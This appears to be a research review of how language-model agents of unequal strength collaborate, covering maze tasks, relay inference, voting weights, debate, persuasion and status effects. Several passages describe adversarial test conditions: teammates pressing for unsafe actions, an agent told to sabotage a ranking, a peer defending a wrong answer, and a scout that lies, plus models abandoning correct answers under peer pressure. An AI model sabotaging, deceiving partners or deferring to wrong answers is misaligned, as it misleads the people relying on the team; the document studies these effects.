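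The result in the table is the same if we compare the mixed pair with the average of the two matched pairs. When the task needs both agents, that average is 58.5%, and the mixed pair scores 4.5 points lower. When either agent is enough, the average is 91.5%, and the mixed pair scores 4.5 points higher. If the agents' success rates are *p* and *q*, the size of the difference is (*p* − *q*)²/2 in both cases, so doubling the gap between the rates quadruples it. When a task needs both agents, a mixed pair can therefore score below the average even if its members work together perfectly well.

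Among other things, the model leaves out that agents tend to fail on the same hard problems. If the weak agent failed every time the strong one did, the pair that needs only one agent to succeed would have a 90% success rate, no better than the strong agent alone, while the pair that needs both would rise from 54% to 60%. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested how well language models judge their teammates from a transcript. Shared difficulty alone predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected from independent failures. Four different Claude models made joint errors about a teammate less often than copies of Opus did (7.5% against 9.0%), although they were individually less accurate.

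Groups also don't always recognise a right answer when one member has it. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), at least one of four models was right on 47.5% of the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, but the teams answered only 28% or 36% correctly, depending on the set-up. Both scores were still well above the members' average of 17.6%.

Finally, the model assumes that each agent's success rate is fixed and that both agents are willing to help. In practice, a partner's messages can raise or lower an agent's chance of success, and exchanging information is itself a task.

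### A maze split between two agents

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 32 models work together, using mazes that an agent can solve alone or with a partner. Each maze was a six-by-six grid with a shortest route of seven to nine steps on average. The researchers made two copies of each maze and hid about half of the cells in each copy, so that the two together showed the whole maze.

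In the joint version, each agent saw one copy. The agents could make only one move at a time and had to agree on each move before it counted. They chose their own way of describing the maze and had up to 50 turns. Another model, GPT-4.1, then read the conversation and extracted the agreed route. The researchers checked this route under many coordinate systems, so a pair did not lose marks for unusual notation.

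The main score measures how far the pair got. If *a* is the length of the shortest route and *b* is the distance still left from the last valid position, the score is

(*a* − *b*) / *a*

A pair that stops two steps short of the goal on an eight-step route scores 6/8, or 0.75. The score is negative if the pair ends up further from the goal than it started. Davidson and colleagues also report how often a pair reached the goal.

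They tested each model in stages:

- Alone with the full map, half of the models solved nearly every maze.
- Alone with both partial copies, about a third of the models did clearly worse, because they had to combine the information.
- Paired with a copy of itself, almost every model did worse than it had alone. Davidson and colleagues call this loss the collaboration gap.
- Paired with a different model, the results depended on both the partner and which agent spoke first.

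OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1-mini could both solve the mazes alone, but their results in pairs were very different.

| Opens the conversation | Moves second | Mean score | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| o3 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.77 | 52% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | o3 | 0.62 | 31% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |

The mixed pair always did worse than two copies of o3, even though o3 could veto any bad move, but it did much better than the both-needed model predicts. If each agent had a fixed success rate, the results for matched pairs would put o3's rate at about 81% and GPT-4.1-mini's at about 10%, so the mixed pair would reach the goal about 8% of the time. It reached it 31% or 52% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini was evidently a far more useful partner to o3 than to a copy of itself.

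The opening messages suggest why. When o3 opened, it defined a coordinate system, described its map, stated the starting position, and asked for the missing cells. GPT-4.1-mini explained what the symbols meant but gave no coordinate system and did not clearly state where it was. Researchers who study conversation call establishing a shared understanding "grounding". Without it, agents can misunderstand each other for a long time. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one agent wrote coordinates as row and column while the other read them as column and row. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) looked the same either way, so neither noticed the mismatch at first.

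The pair's method depended heavily on which model spoke first. When GPT-4.1-mini spoke first, o3 partly imitated its format. o3 still proposed a coordinate system, but it planned only the next few moves and no longer tried to reconstruct the whole map. GPT-4.1-mini likewise adopted o3's conventions when o3 spoke first.

A wider analysis of 53 pairings supports this explanation. Conversations with more grounding had better outcomes (a correlation of 0.69 across pairings). Pairs that planned more than three moves ahead scored 0.75 on average, against 0.47 for the others, but planning ahead did not help pairs that had done no grounding. Language models did the labelling, and because these results are correlations, other differences between the models may explain part of them.

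### Strength and family in the maze task

A mixed pair usually scored no better than two copies of its stronger member, and it did not always beat two copies of its weaker one. Two copies of Grok 3 scored 0.41, and two copies of GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.39. A pair with one of each scored 0.42 when Grok 3 started but only 0.16 when GPT-4.1-mini did. By contrast, in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), early results on the cooperative card game Hanabi showed teams that mixed Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini scoring between teams made up of only one of the models.

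Davidson and colleagues suggest that models work better with members of their own family. They cite Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which gained a lot from working with Gemini 2.5 Flash and nothing from working with GPT-4.1. That comparison alone is weak evidence, because Flash is also the better collaborator. When paired with itself, Flash scores 0.76, while GPT-4.1 scores 0.55. Their full results allow a better test, since Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini are about equally weak. The table gives mean scores when the stronger model opens.

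| Opens the conversation | With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | With GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| A copy of the weak model | 0.36 | 0.39 |

Each strong model did better with the weak model from its own family, by 0.13 and 0.15. This looks like a real effect of family, separate from strength. However, GPT-4.1-mini did better with Flash than with GPT-4.1, so a good collaborator from another family can help more than a mediocre one from the same family.

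Solo strength was also a poor predictor of how well a model worked with a partner. The small Grok 3 Mini scored 0.90 with a copy of itself, more than double the larger Grok 3's score, and 0.74 when it went first with GPT-4.1-mini. It challenged wrong moves instead of deferring to its partner. Gemini 2.5 Pro was stronger than Flash, but when it went first with Flash-Lite the pair scored 0.54, compared with 0.71 when Flash went first. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to Pro's short messages, which were enough for another copy of Pro but not for a weaker model.

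These models date from 2025, and the collaboration gap has since narrowed for the best models. Even in this experiment, two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.99. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compares solo and team results on tasks that each model can solve alone. Frontier models lost 3.2 points when working in a team whose members caused no trouble, while models with downloadable weights lost 17. When a teammate did cause a problem, such as pressing for something unsafe, frontier models lost a further 25 points and models with downloadable weights a further 42. For a strong model, the main difficulty now seems to be coping with a poor teammate rather than working in a team.

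### Relay inference

If the opening matters so much, it may be enough to use a strong model only at the start, which Davidson and colleagues call relay inference. They were considering an owner whose agent must work with someone else's weak agent and who wants to know when an expensive model is worth using.

In the experiment, o3 and a weak model exchanged two, four, six or eight messages. A fresh copy of the weak model then took o3's place and continued from the same conversation, so two weak models finished the maze. When the handover came after two messages, o3 had sent only one of them. It had seen only half of the maze when it wrote that message, so it could not give its partner the solution, but it could establish the coordinate system and ask for the right information.

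That single message substantially improved the results of both weak models tested, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Davidson and colleagues report that relay inference closed much of the collaboration gap. For comparison, keeping o3 in the conversation throughout raised GPT-4.1-mini's score from 0.39 to 0.77. Relay inference could greatly reduce the use of o3, since conversations typically took 20 to 40 messages and o3 would otherwise have written half of them.

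The researchers also tried the reverse, in which two weak models began and o3 replaced one of them later. This worked less well the longer the weak models had been talking, probably because o3 continued in their style. The strong model therefore helped more when it started the work than when it joined later. *Multi-Agent Relay Thinking* (2026) describes a more flexible handover, in which models bid to start or continue a line of reasoning based on their confidence.

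GPT-4.1-mini could solve these mazes alone, so it lacked a good way to share information. Relay inference should help much less if the weak model cannot do the work that remains after a good opening message.

### When the weak agent has to finish the work

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, studied pairs with a much larger gap. Their strong agents ran on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their weak agents on Qwen2.5-0.5B or Llama-3.2-1B, which have around half a billion and one billion parameters. In the arithmetic and programming tasks, one agent wrote an outline and the other completed it. In mixed pairs, the strong agent wrote the outline, so a correct result needed both agents.

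The table gives average scores. For delivery routes, the score measures how close the proposed route was to the best one. The last four rows all show results for strong–weak pairs.

| Set-up | Arithmetic (GSM8K) | Short programs (MBPP) | Delivery routes (CVRP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two strong agents | 79.0% | 79.0% | 83.0% |
| Two weak agents | 52.0% | 40.0% | 69.3% |
| Strong–weak, no added guidance | 45.0% | 36.5% | 65.0% |
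| Strong–weak, step-by-step prompt | 51.0% | 43.5% | 66.6% |
| Strong–weak, adaptive guidance | 64.0% | 43.5% | 71.6% |
| Adaptive guidance and past examples | 69.0% | 46.0% | 81.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the weak agent limits what the pair can do. The large drop in performance from two strong agents to a mixed pair supports this. A good outline did not help much when the agent following it could barely do arithmetic. *MECoBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulated physical tasks. A strong leader helped a team complete more parts of a task, but overall success still depended heavily on the workers.

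Wang and colleagues also claim that a strong partner can be worse than a weak one because its guidance overloads the weak agent, but the evidence is thin. Each pair attempted only 50 arithmetic problems and 50 programs, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, as large as the difference between the mixed and weak pairs in arithmetic. The pattern was also inconsistent, since Llama scored 46% in arithmetic with a copy of itself, 48% with GPT-4o and 38% with Claude. In their worked example, both pairs got the area of a rectangle wrong. The rectangle is 8 cm long and its width is 3 cm less, so its area is 40 cm², but the mixed pair answered 25 and the weak pair 64.

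Their remedy adjusts the help to how well the weak agent seems to understand the problem. It borrows the idea of entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a variable takes its possible values with probabilities *p*ᵢ, its entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Entropy is zero when one value is certain and highest when all values are equally likely. Wang and colleagues score each reply from the weak agent by adding terms for varied vocabulary, uncertain words such as "maybe" and poor structure, and subtracting terms for coherence and relevance. Only the vocabulary term is strictly an entropy. The others are rules of thumb for spotting a confused answer.

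The score determines how the strong agent helps next. In the first round, if the score is 2.0 or lower, the strong agent gives light guidance by checking and correcting the reply. Between 2.0 and 3.5, it also offers a framework for the problem, and above 3.5 it breaks the problem into small steps. In one illustration, a confused reply scores 4.2 and gets detailed help, while the next scores 1.8 and gets only a check. The fullest version also gives the weak agent the three most similar problems from a store of past successes.

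The cut-offs fall by 0.2 per round, up to a total of 0.6. Wang and colleagues describe this as a way to withdraw help gradually, but it means that the same score can lead to more guidance in later rounds. A score of 1.8 leads to light guidance in round one and to moderate guidance in round three, when the lower cut-off is 1.6.

With past examples, the method raised the mixed pairs' average by 24 points in arithmetic, 9.5 in programming and 16.3 in routing. The largest single gain was for Claude and Llama in arithmetic, from 38% to 78%. The "no guidance" scores in this comparison match the ordinary mixed pairs' scores, although Wang and colleagues also describe them as results for an agent working alone. In programming, guidance without the past examples did no better than a simple prompt to reason step by step.

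It is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from measuring the weak agent's understanding, because the method also lets the weak agent retry until the strong agent accepts the answer or the rounds run out. Retries with a capable checker should raise the score on their own, since they make the task more like one where a single success is enough. The guided pairs still did worse than two strong agents in all three tasks, so the method is mainly of interest to an owner who has to use the weak model for the final work.

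### Long tasks in a shared world

In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) tested cooperation on a longer task than mazes or arithmetic problems, a survival game called ALEM. Three agents explore, gather resources, make tools, trade and fight. One is a warrior, one a forager and one a miner, and each is better at its own kind of work.

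The game has two kinds of reward. Base-task reward comes from ordinary achievements, such as making a tool, and the team is rewarded once for each achievement, whichever agent unlocks it. Coordination reward comes from tasks that need several agents. Some require agents to act on the same target in the same step, and others require one agent to finish what another has started within a short time, which is three to six steps on the hardest setting.

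Doing well on base tasks did not guarantee doing well on coordination tasks. Among 13 models that played in teams of identical copies on the hardest setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 13.8% of the possible base-task reward and 17.5% of the coordination reward. GPT-5.4 came second on base tasks with 11.8% but earned only 4.2% for coordination. The much smaller Gemma 4 26B earned 5.9% on base tasks and 9.5% for coordination. GPT-5.4 could therefore count as a strong or a weak partner, depending on which kind of task matters.

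The researchers then tested six mixed teams. They compared each team's result with the average its three models had earned in teams of identical copies, which is one of several possible baselines. The table shows the differences in percentage points.

| Team | Base-task reward | Coordination reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, 26B and 31B | +1.1 | −1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B | +2.0 | −2.9 |
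| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6-27B | +0.5 | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-27B | +1.8 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro as warrior, Gemma 4 26B and 31B | −0.1 | −6.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro as miner, Gemma 4 26B and 31B | +1.0 | −3.3 |

All six teams lost coordination reward, by 3.3 points on average. Five of the six gained base-task reward, and the average gain was 1.1 points. The two effects nearly cancelled out in most teams, so a single total score would have hidden them.

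The simple model from the start of this section predicts the direction of both effects. Any one agent can earn a base-task reward for the team, so a mixed team should beat the average of the matched teams. Coordination tasks need several agents to succeed, so a mixed team should fall below that average. But the observed loss is much larger than the model predicts. If the coordination scores are treated as success rates on tasks that need two agents, the team of Gemini and two Gemma agents should lose about half a point. It lost 3.3 or 6.9 points, depending on the roles.

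Something else probably made these teams coordinate badly. Tessera and colleagues suggest that different models may communicate differently, plan over different periods, or act in ways their partners do not expect. They did not test this directly, but they did show that coordination depends on messages. When they removed communication from teams of identical models, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3% and Gemma 4 31B's from 8.8% to 3.8%, while base-task scores changed much less. Timing, which is essential when agents must act in the same step, came up in 36% of Gemini's messages and 22% of Gemma's.

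Adding the strongest model, Gemini, did not improve the team's performance. With Gemini as warrior and two Gemma models as partners, the team scored 5.0% for coordination, while teams of three copies of either Gemma model scored 9.5% and 8.8%. Making Gemini the miner raised the mixed team's score to 8.6%, so the assignment of roles explains some of the gap.

The only team from a single model family had the smallest coordination loss, even though its weakest member scored just 3.2%. This fits the maze results, where models worked better with partners from their own family. But six teams in one game, most tested on only ten generated worlds, are too few to separate the effect of family from that of strength.

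### When a different partner breaks a deadlock

Differences between agents can also help, especially when the agents can't communicate. If two identical agents see two equally good targets, they may both choose the same one, collide, reason the same way about the collision, and collide again. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the symmetry trap.

In the DivvyBench test, two agents must take eight targets within ten steps. The agents choose at the same time and cannot send messages. Some targets must be divided between the agents, so an agent takes one only if its partner chooses a different target. Others must be shared, so the team takes one only if both agents choose it in the same step. Some rounds contain both kinds.

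Identical agents can fail at dividing targets even if they choose at random. If both draw from the same probabilities over eight targets, their chance of choosing different ones is at most 7/8. Two agents need at least four steps to take all eight, with eight, six, four and then two targets left. Their chance of never colliding is therefore at most

7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27

Randomness also makes the agents less likely to meet at targets they must share. Predicting the partner's choice, an approach known as theory of mind, can fail too, because an agent that predicts an identical partner largely repeats its own reasoning. If both agents switch targets to avoid a collision, they may collide at the new one.

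Yuan and colleagues' solution, called Theory of Scene, has each agent use the scene both can see to work out how to divide the task. The agents have different public labels, such as Leader and Follower, which determine the part each takes. With this method, two copies of Qwen3.5-35B succeeded in 99.6% of rounds, compared with 46% to 71% for six other methods.

The researchers then replaced one of the two agents with Gemma 4 26B or the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The table shows average success across all three kinds of round, with the result for two copies of Gemma in the last column.

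| Method | Two Qwen 35B | Qwen 35B and Gemma 26B | Qwen 35B and Qwen 9B | Two Gemma 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (reason, then act) | 64.7% | 68.2% | 52.4% | 64.7% |
| Focal (choose what stands out) | 46.4% | 61.6% | 41.8% | 50.2% |
| CFD (reject arbitrary conventions) | 53.3% | 82.2% | 42.2% | 82.2% |
| Classic theory of mind | 71.1% | 83.8% | 66.2% | 78.0% |
| ProAgent (infer partner's intention) | 58.4% | 79.3% | 58.2% | 75.1% |
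| HypMinds (test ideas about partner) | 58.4% | 74.7% | 61.6% | 84.9% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.6% | 100.0% | 98.2% | 100.0% |

The other six methods all did better with Gemma as the partner. Part of the gain may come from Gemma being good at this task, since with CFD the mixed pair only equaled two copies of Gemma. But with four methods, the mixed pair beat both same-model pairs, which is good evidence that the difference between the models helped.

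The weaker Qwen3.5-9B did not significantly improve any method's average, but it did help to break deadlocks. With HypMinds, success at dividing targets rose from 66.0% to 89.3%. The weaker partner was less reliable, however, when the agents had to meet or when a round contained both kinds of target. With ReAct, success at shared targets fell from 96.7% to 78.0%.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that a different partner improves prediction-based methods only if it is also capable. That is plausible, but their experiment does not fully separate the effect of a partner's strength from that of its model family. The capable partner came from another family, while the weak one came from the same family as the agent it joined. Testing a weak partner from a third family, or a different but equally strong Qwen model, would show which difference matters more.

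The benefit may also be limited to agents that act at the same time without communicating. If they could send even one message, they could agree on who takes which target and would not need to differ to avoid a collision. Theory of Scene achieves much the same coordination without messages, which is probably why its results hardly changed with the partner.

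## Discussion and voting: which model changes the other's answer

In the maze task, o3 partly copied a weaker partner's format. When models answer questions together, a strong model may also adopt a weaker partner's answer. Some groups avoid this by voting without discussion, but voting can still leave a group less accurate than its best member.

### When one model should outvote two

Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question. One is right 90% of the time and the other two 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A simple majority is right in three cases:

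- All three models are right: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 32.4%
- The strong model and one weak model are right: 0.9 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 43.2%
- Only the two weak models are right: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6%

The total is 79.2%, so the owner would do better to ask the strong model alone. Most of the loss comes from questions where the strong model is right but the two weak models outvote it.

Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time, two weaker models are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The strong model votes yes and the other two vote no. If yes is correct, the chance of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 14.4%. If no is correct, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 3.6%. If both answers were equally likely before the vote, yes is now four times as likely as no, even though it lost 2 to 1.

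In general, a vote from a model with accuracy *p* multiplies the odds of its answer by *p*/(1 − *p*). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote should have the weight

*w* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

and the group should choose the answer with the larger total. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) credits this rule to Nitzan and Paroush. The strong model's weight is log 9, or about 2.20, and each weak model's is log 1.5, or about 0.41. Six weak models would have to agree to outvote the strong one.

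With these weights, the example group always follows its strong member and scores 90%, so the other two add nothing. When the other two agree, they should outvote the strong member only if each is right more than 75% of the time. If each were right 80% of the time, a simple majority vote would score 92.8%.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extends the rule to questions with *K* possible answers, where the weight becomes log((*K* − 1)*p*/(1 − *p*)). It proves that no other way of combining the votes is more accurate if the errors are independent. Agreement counts for more when there are more options, because models that err independently are then less likely to choose the same wrong answer. With six options, the two weak models in the example should outvote the strong one when they agree.

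### Shared errors and unknown accuracies

In practice, models often choose the same wrong answer. If the two weak models in the example always gave the same answer, they would decide every vote, and the majority would be right only 60% of the time. Weighting votes by log-odds would also count their shared answer twice.

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) tested Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on trading signals for the same stocks and dates. It converts the average correlation between their errors, *ρ*, into an effective number of independent voters:

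*n* = 3 / (1 + 2*ρ*)

The three models came from different developers, but their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so together they were equivalent to only about 1.03 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time; it would have been right 64.9% of the time if their errors had been independent.

The same problem affects larger groups. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. Replacing weak voters with strong ones therefore makes the votes more accurate but may also make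 them less independent.

The weights also require an estimate of each model's accuracy. If the owner of the example group believed that the weak models were right 80% of the time, they could together outvote the strong one, and the group's accuracy would fall back to 79.2%. An owner can estimate accuracy by testing the models on questions with known answers, but may not have such questions for the task at hand.

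Ai and colleagues estimate accuracy from how often the models agree. In the example, the strong model agrees with each weak one on 58% of questions, while the weak ones agree with each other on 52%. These rates are enough to calculate all three accuracies if the models do better than chance and make their errors independently. Models that make the same errors also agree often, so this method can overestimate their accuracy.

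Ai and colleagues tested the method with four models, including GPT-4o. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, voting with estimated weights scored 90.4%, compared with 89.3% for a simple majority and 91.0% for the best single model. On a test of which answer people prefer, the weighted vote scored 73.7% and the best model 73.1%. Estimated weights usually improve on a simple majority, but the group can still do worse than its best model.

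### Persuasion in one exchange

In a discussion, unlike in a vote, models can change their answers. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) measured how far a single exchange shifts a model's decision. They tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. The models judged whether a statement was positive or negative, answered yes-or-no commonsense questions, and decided whether a remark was sarcastic.

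Each model first answered every item ten times, with explanations. The researchers then showed one model, the judge, its own answer and an opposing answer from another model, the peer, and the judge answered ten more times. The influence score is the rise in the probability that the judge gives the peer's answer. If a judge calls a remark sarcastic in none of its first ten answers but in eight of the ten it gives after reading the peer's explanation, the score for that remark is 0.8.

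Most scores were above 0.5, so the judges often abandoned their first answers. The listener mattered more than the speaker, since the standard deviation across models and tasks was 0.19 for average susceptibility and 0.10 for average persuasiveness.

Size did not reliably predict which model persuaded the other. In mixed pairs from the Gemma and Llama families, the smaller model was at least as persuasive as the larger one, but small Qwen models had little influence on large ones. GPT-OSS-20B, with less than a third of the parameters of the largest models, was both persuasive and hard to persuade. On sarcasm, its influence scores as a peer ranged from 0.53 to 0.89, and its susceptibility was only 0.28.

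Certainty did not protect a model from influence either. Gemma-27B gave the same answer all ten times for 99.95% of the sarcasm items, yet its susceptibility on that task was 0.89. Gemma always gave one label to about 92% of the items, although the correct labels were roughly balanced. Its consistency probably reflected a default answer more than any evidence in the text, and a peer's explanation could easily change that answer.

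Part of a model's influence seems to come from the quality of its explanations. Laustsen and colleagues swapped the answers and explanations of GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-70B, so that each model received its own reasoning as if it had come from the other. The influence on Llama fell from 0.58 to 0.43, while the influence on GPT-OSS rose from 0.11 to 0.39. Both models gave more weight to GPT-OSS's reasoning, whichever model it was attributed to.

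How easily a model is persuaded also depends on its partner. GPT-OSS was more easily persuaded by a copy of itself than by other models, while the reverse was true of Llama-70B. But two copies of a model can disagree only on items that the model answers inconsistently, so these comparisons partly involve different items.

The influence score does not measure whether the judge moved toward the right answer. Exchanges improved accuracy most on sarcasm, the hardest task, and generally reduced it on sentiment, the easiest. The experiment used compressed versions of the models, allowed only one exchange and included none of the large commercial models.

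### Debates between strong and weak models

In a typical debate experiment, each model answers alone, reads the others' answers and reasoning, and revises its own over one or more rounds. A majority vote then decides the group's answer. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran two-round debates among GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Answering alone, the models scored 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% on MMLU. The table compares a vote on the first answers with a vote after the debate.

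| Group | Commonsense questions | MMLU | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT, one Llama | 74.8% → 74.0% | 82.6% → 81.0% | 93.6% → 94.6% |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| One GPT, two Mistral | 62.4% → 59.4% | 65.8% → 58.8% | 90.2% → 87.8% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
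| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

Wynn and colleagues conclude that debate can reduce accuracy even when strong models outnumber weak ones. The table supports this only weakly, since groups with two GPT agents lost at most 2.2 points, and the standard errors are often that large. The losses are clearer in groups of mostly weak models. Debate can also reduce accuracy without a capability gap, as when three copies of Mistral fell from 33.6% to 24.4% on MMLU. But debate helped some mixed groups, especially in maths, where an agent can check another's working.

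More answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Agents that had kept their answers in the first round were less resistant to changing them in the second.

A model is sometimes right to give way. If three equally good models are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a lone dissenter is right only 30% of the time and should usually switch. The strong model in the voting example should not switch, because it is right in 80% of the cases where both others disagree with it. An agent that does not know its partners' accuracy cannot distinguish these situations by counting votes, so it has to judge the partners' reasoning. The debate prompt may also have encouraged switching, because it described the other answers as advice and asked for an updated answer. Wynn and colleagues told the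 agents to maximise a payoff for correct answers, but this did not reduce the harmful changes.

A team may do worse than its expert even when it knows who the expert is. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* used a classic exercise in which a team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a disaster at sea. The researchers made one of four agents the expert by giving it the official reasoning, so it had better information rather than a stronger model. The team's error was 56% larger than the expert's when the others did not know who the expert was, and 59% larger when they did. In transcripts from a similar exercise set on the moon, the non-experts often proposed a position halfway between the expert's and their own. Teams that compromised more did worse, and larger teams fell further behind their expert.

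Questions with a single correct answer leave less room for compromise. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, telling the agents which of them had the most expertise on each question raised the team's score from 76% to 83%, above the best member's 78%. But the researchers identified these experts using the correct answers, which an owner would not have for new questions. Compromise can also limit the harm one agent does. When the researchers instructed one agent to sabotage a ranking, the team's result hardly changed.

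### When debate helps

Later experiments show more clearly when a weaker model gains from debate. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, put two copies of one model, the receivers, in a debate with a different model, the peer. They compared the receivers' improvement with that of the same model debating only copies of itself. Across nine pairings on maths problems, they found approximately that

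gain ≈ *κ* × advantage × reception

where *κ* is a constant close to 1. Advantage is how much more accurate the peer is than the receivers, and counts as zero if the peer is weaker. Reception is the chance that a receiver that starts out wrong becomes right after one exchange with a peer that started out right.

The close fit is partly built into the formula, because if the peer can solve everything the receivers can, its advantage equals the share of problems on which it can help them. A better test came from two further pairings with Qwen-7B as the receiver. Gemma-12B had an advantage of 9.1 points and GPT-OSS-120B one of 21.5, while reception was almost the same, at 62% and 60%. The formula predicted gains of 6.6 and 15.1 points, and the actual gains were 7.9 and 16.9. Qwen accepted correct answers about as readily from either peer, but the stronger peer gave more of them. A test with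 a larger Qwen model as the peer showed no clear sign that models accept answers more readily from their own family.

A weaker peer mostly replaced some errors with others. Qwen-7B was 10.8 points less accurate than the two copies of Gemma-12B it joined on questions that require several facts. The Gemma agents still adopted its correct answers 62.5% of the time, but they also adopted wrong ones, so the net gain was only 1.2 points.

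Although the weak models improved, the group did no better than its strong member. In the five settings where Nilayam and colleagues could compare them fully, the group's best majority score never exceeded the strong peer's best score in the same debate. Debates also used 41 to 87 times as many tokens as one call to the stronger model, so using that model directly is usually better if the owner can. Relying on a strong peer is also risky. After four rounds, GPT-OSS-120B had raised Qwen's accuracy by 21.4 points, but when the researchers told GPT-OSS-120B to defend a wrong answer, Qwen's accuracy ended up 6.2 points lower than it was without that peer.

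In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested whether debate improves on a vote among the same mixed group of models. They formed 80 teams of three from a pool of mostly small open-weight models. They had each team debate for three rounds and compared the result with a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same models. Debate scored 88.4% and voting 89.4%. Weighting the votes by each model's solo accuracy widened voting's lead.

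Unlike Wynn and colleagues, Ferreira and colleagues found more helpful changes (7.6% of answers) than harmful ones (4.0%). Mixed teams also corrected 64% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% for teams of identical models. But extra independent answers corrected at least as many errors as debate did, and nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange.

Some mixed debates produce large gains. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a team of Llama and Ministral scored 62.0% on difficult arithmetic problems, compared with 39.3% for an all-Llama team and 20.7% for an all-Ministral team. But in six of eight comparisons, mixed teams did worse than the better of the two same-model teams. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) also found that mixed groups of similar-sized models only occasionally beat the best same-model group.

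Training may make debate more useful. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trained small Qwen models to debate and then combined two generations of them in one group. Debate raised the group's average accuracy by 5 points and improved its score on all four tests. This suggests that models can learn to use a partner's answer better, although both generations came from the same model family.

### Unreliable sources and unshared facts

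A model in a discussion needs to reject false claims but accept a true one even when only one partner knows it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports separate tests of these abilities in Claude models.

In the first test, a model made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. Four scouts each reported part of the truth, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the model that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped enough that it could notice when one scout contradicted the others. As the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still got about 85% of its routing decisions right, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. The scouts followed scripts, so this difference comes from the models receiving the reports, not from how persuasive the liar was.

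The second test used what psychologists call a hidden profile. For example, four agents might have to choose between two job candidates. All four know several good points about the first, but each also knows a different, stronger point for the second. If they discuss only what they all know, they choose the wrong person. Anthropic gave groups of four agents problems like this about hiring, property and investment, with 400 runs for each model.

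Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, because the facts all the agents had in common pointed to the wrong answer. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups failed at sharing and using the facts rather than at weighing them.

Each group used only one model, so the test does not show what happens when a strong agent joins weak ones. A Mythos 5 agent might draw out facts that weaker partners would not volunteer, but it might also fail to convince them of the facts it holds. The outcome could depend on which agent held the decisive fact.

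Making a model more sceptical would help it against a lying scout, but could lead it to dismiss a partner who is the only one to know an important fact.

### Real strength and assigned status

A higher rank in the prompt can also give an agent more influence. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave pairs of agents unequal roles, such as manager and employee or principal and teacher. The lower-ranking agents were easier to persuade.

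PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations* reports that a low-status agent persuaded a Qwen model 25% of the time and a high-status agent nearly 31% of the time. Both agents made the same argument, so the difference of about 6 points came from status rather than better reasoning.

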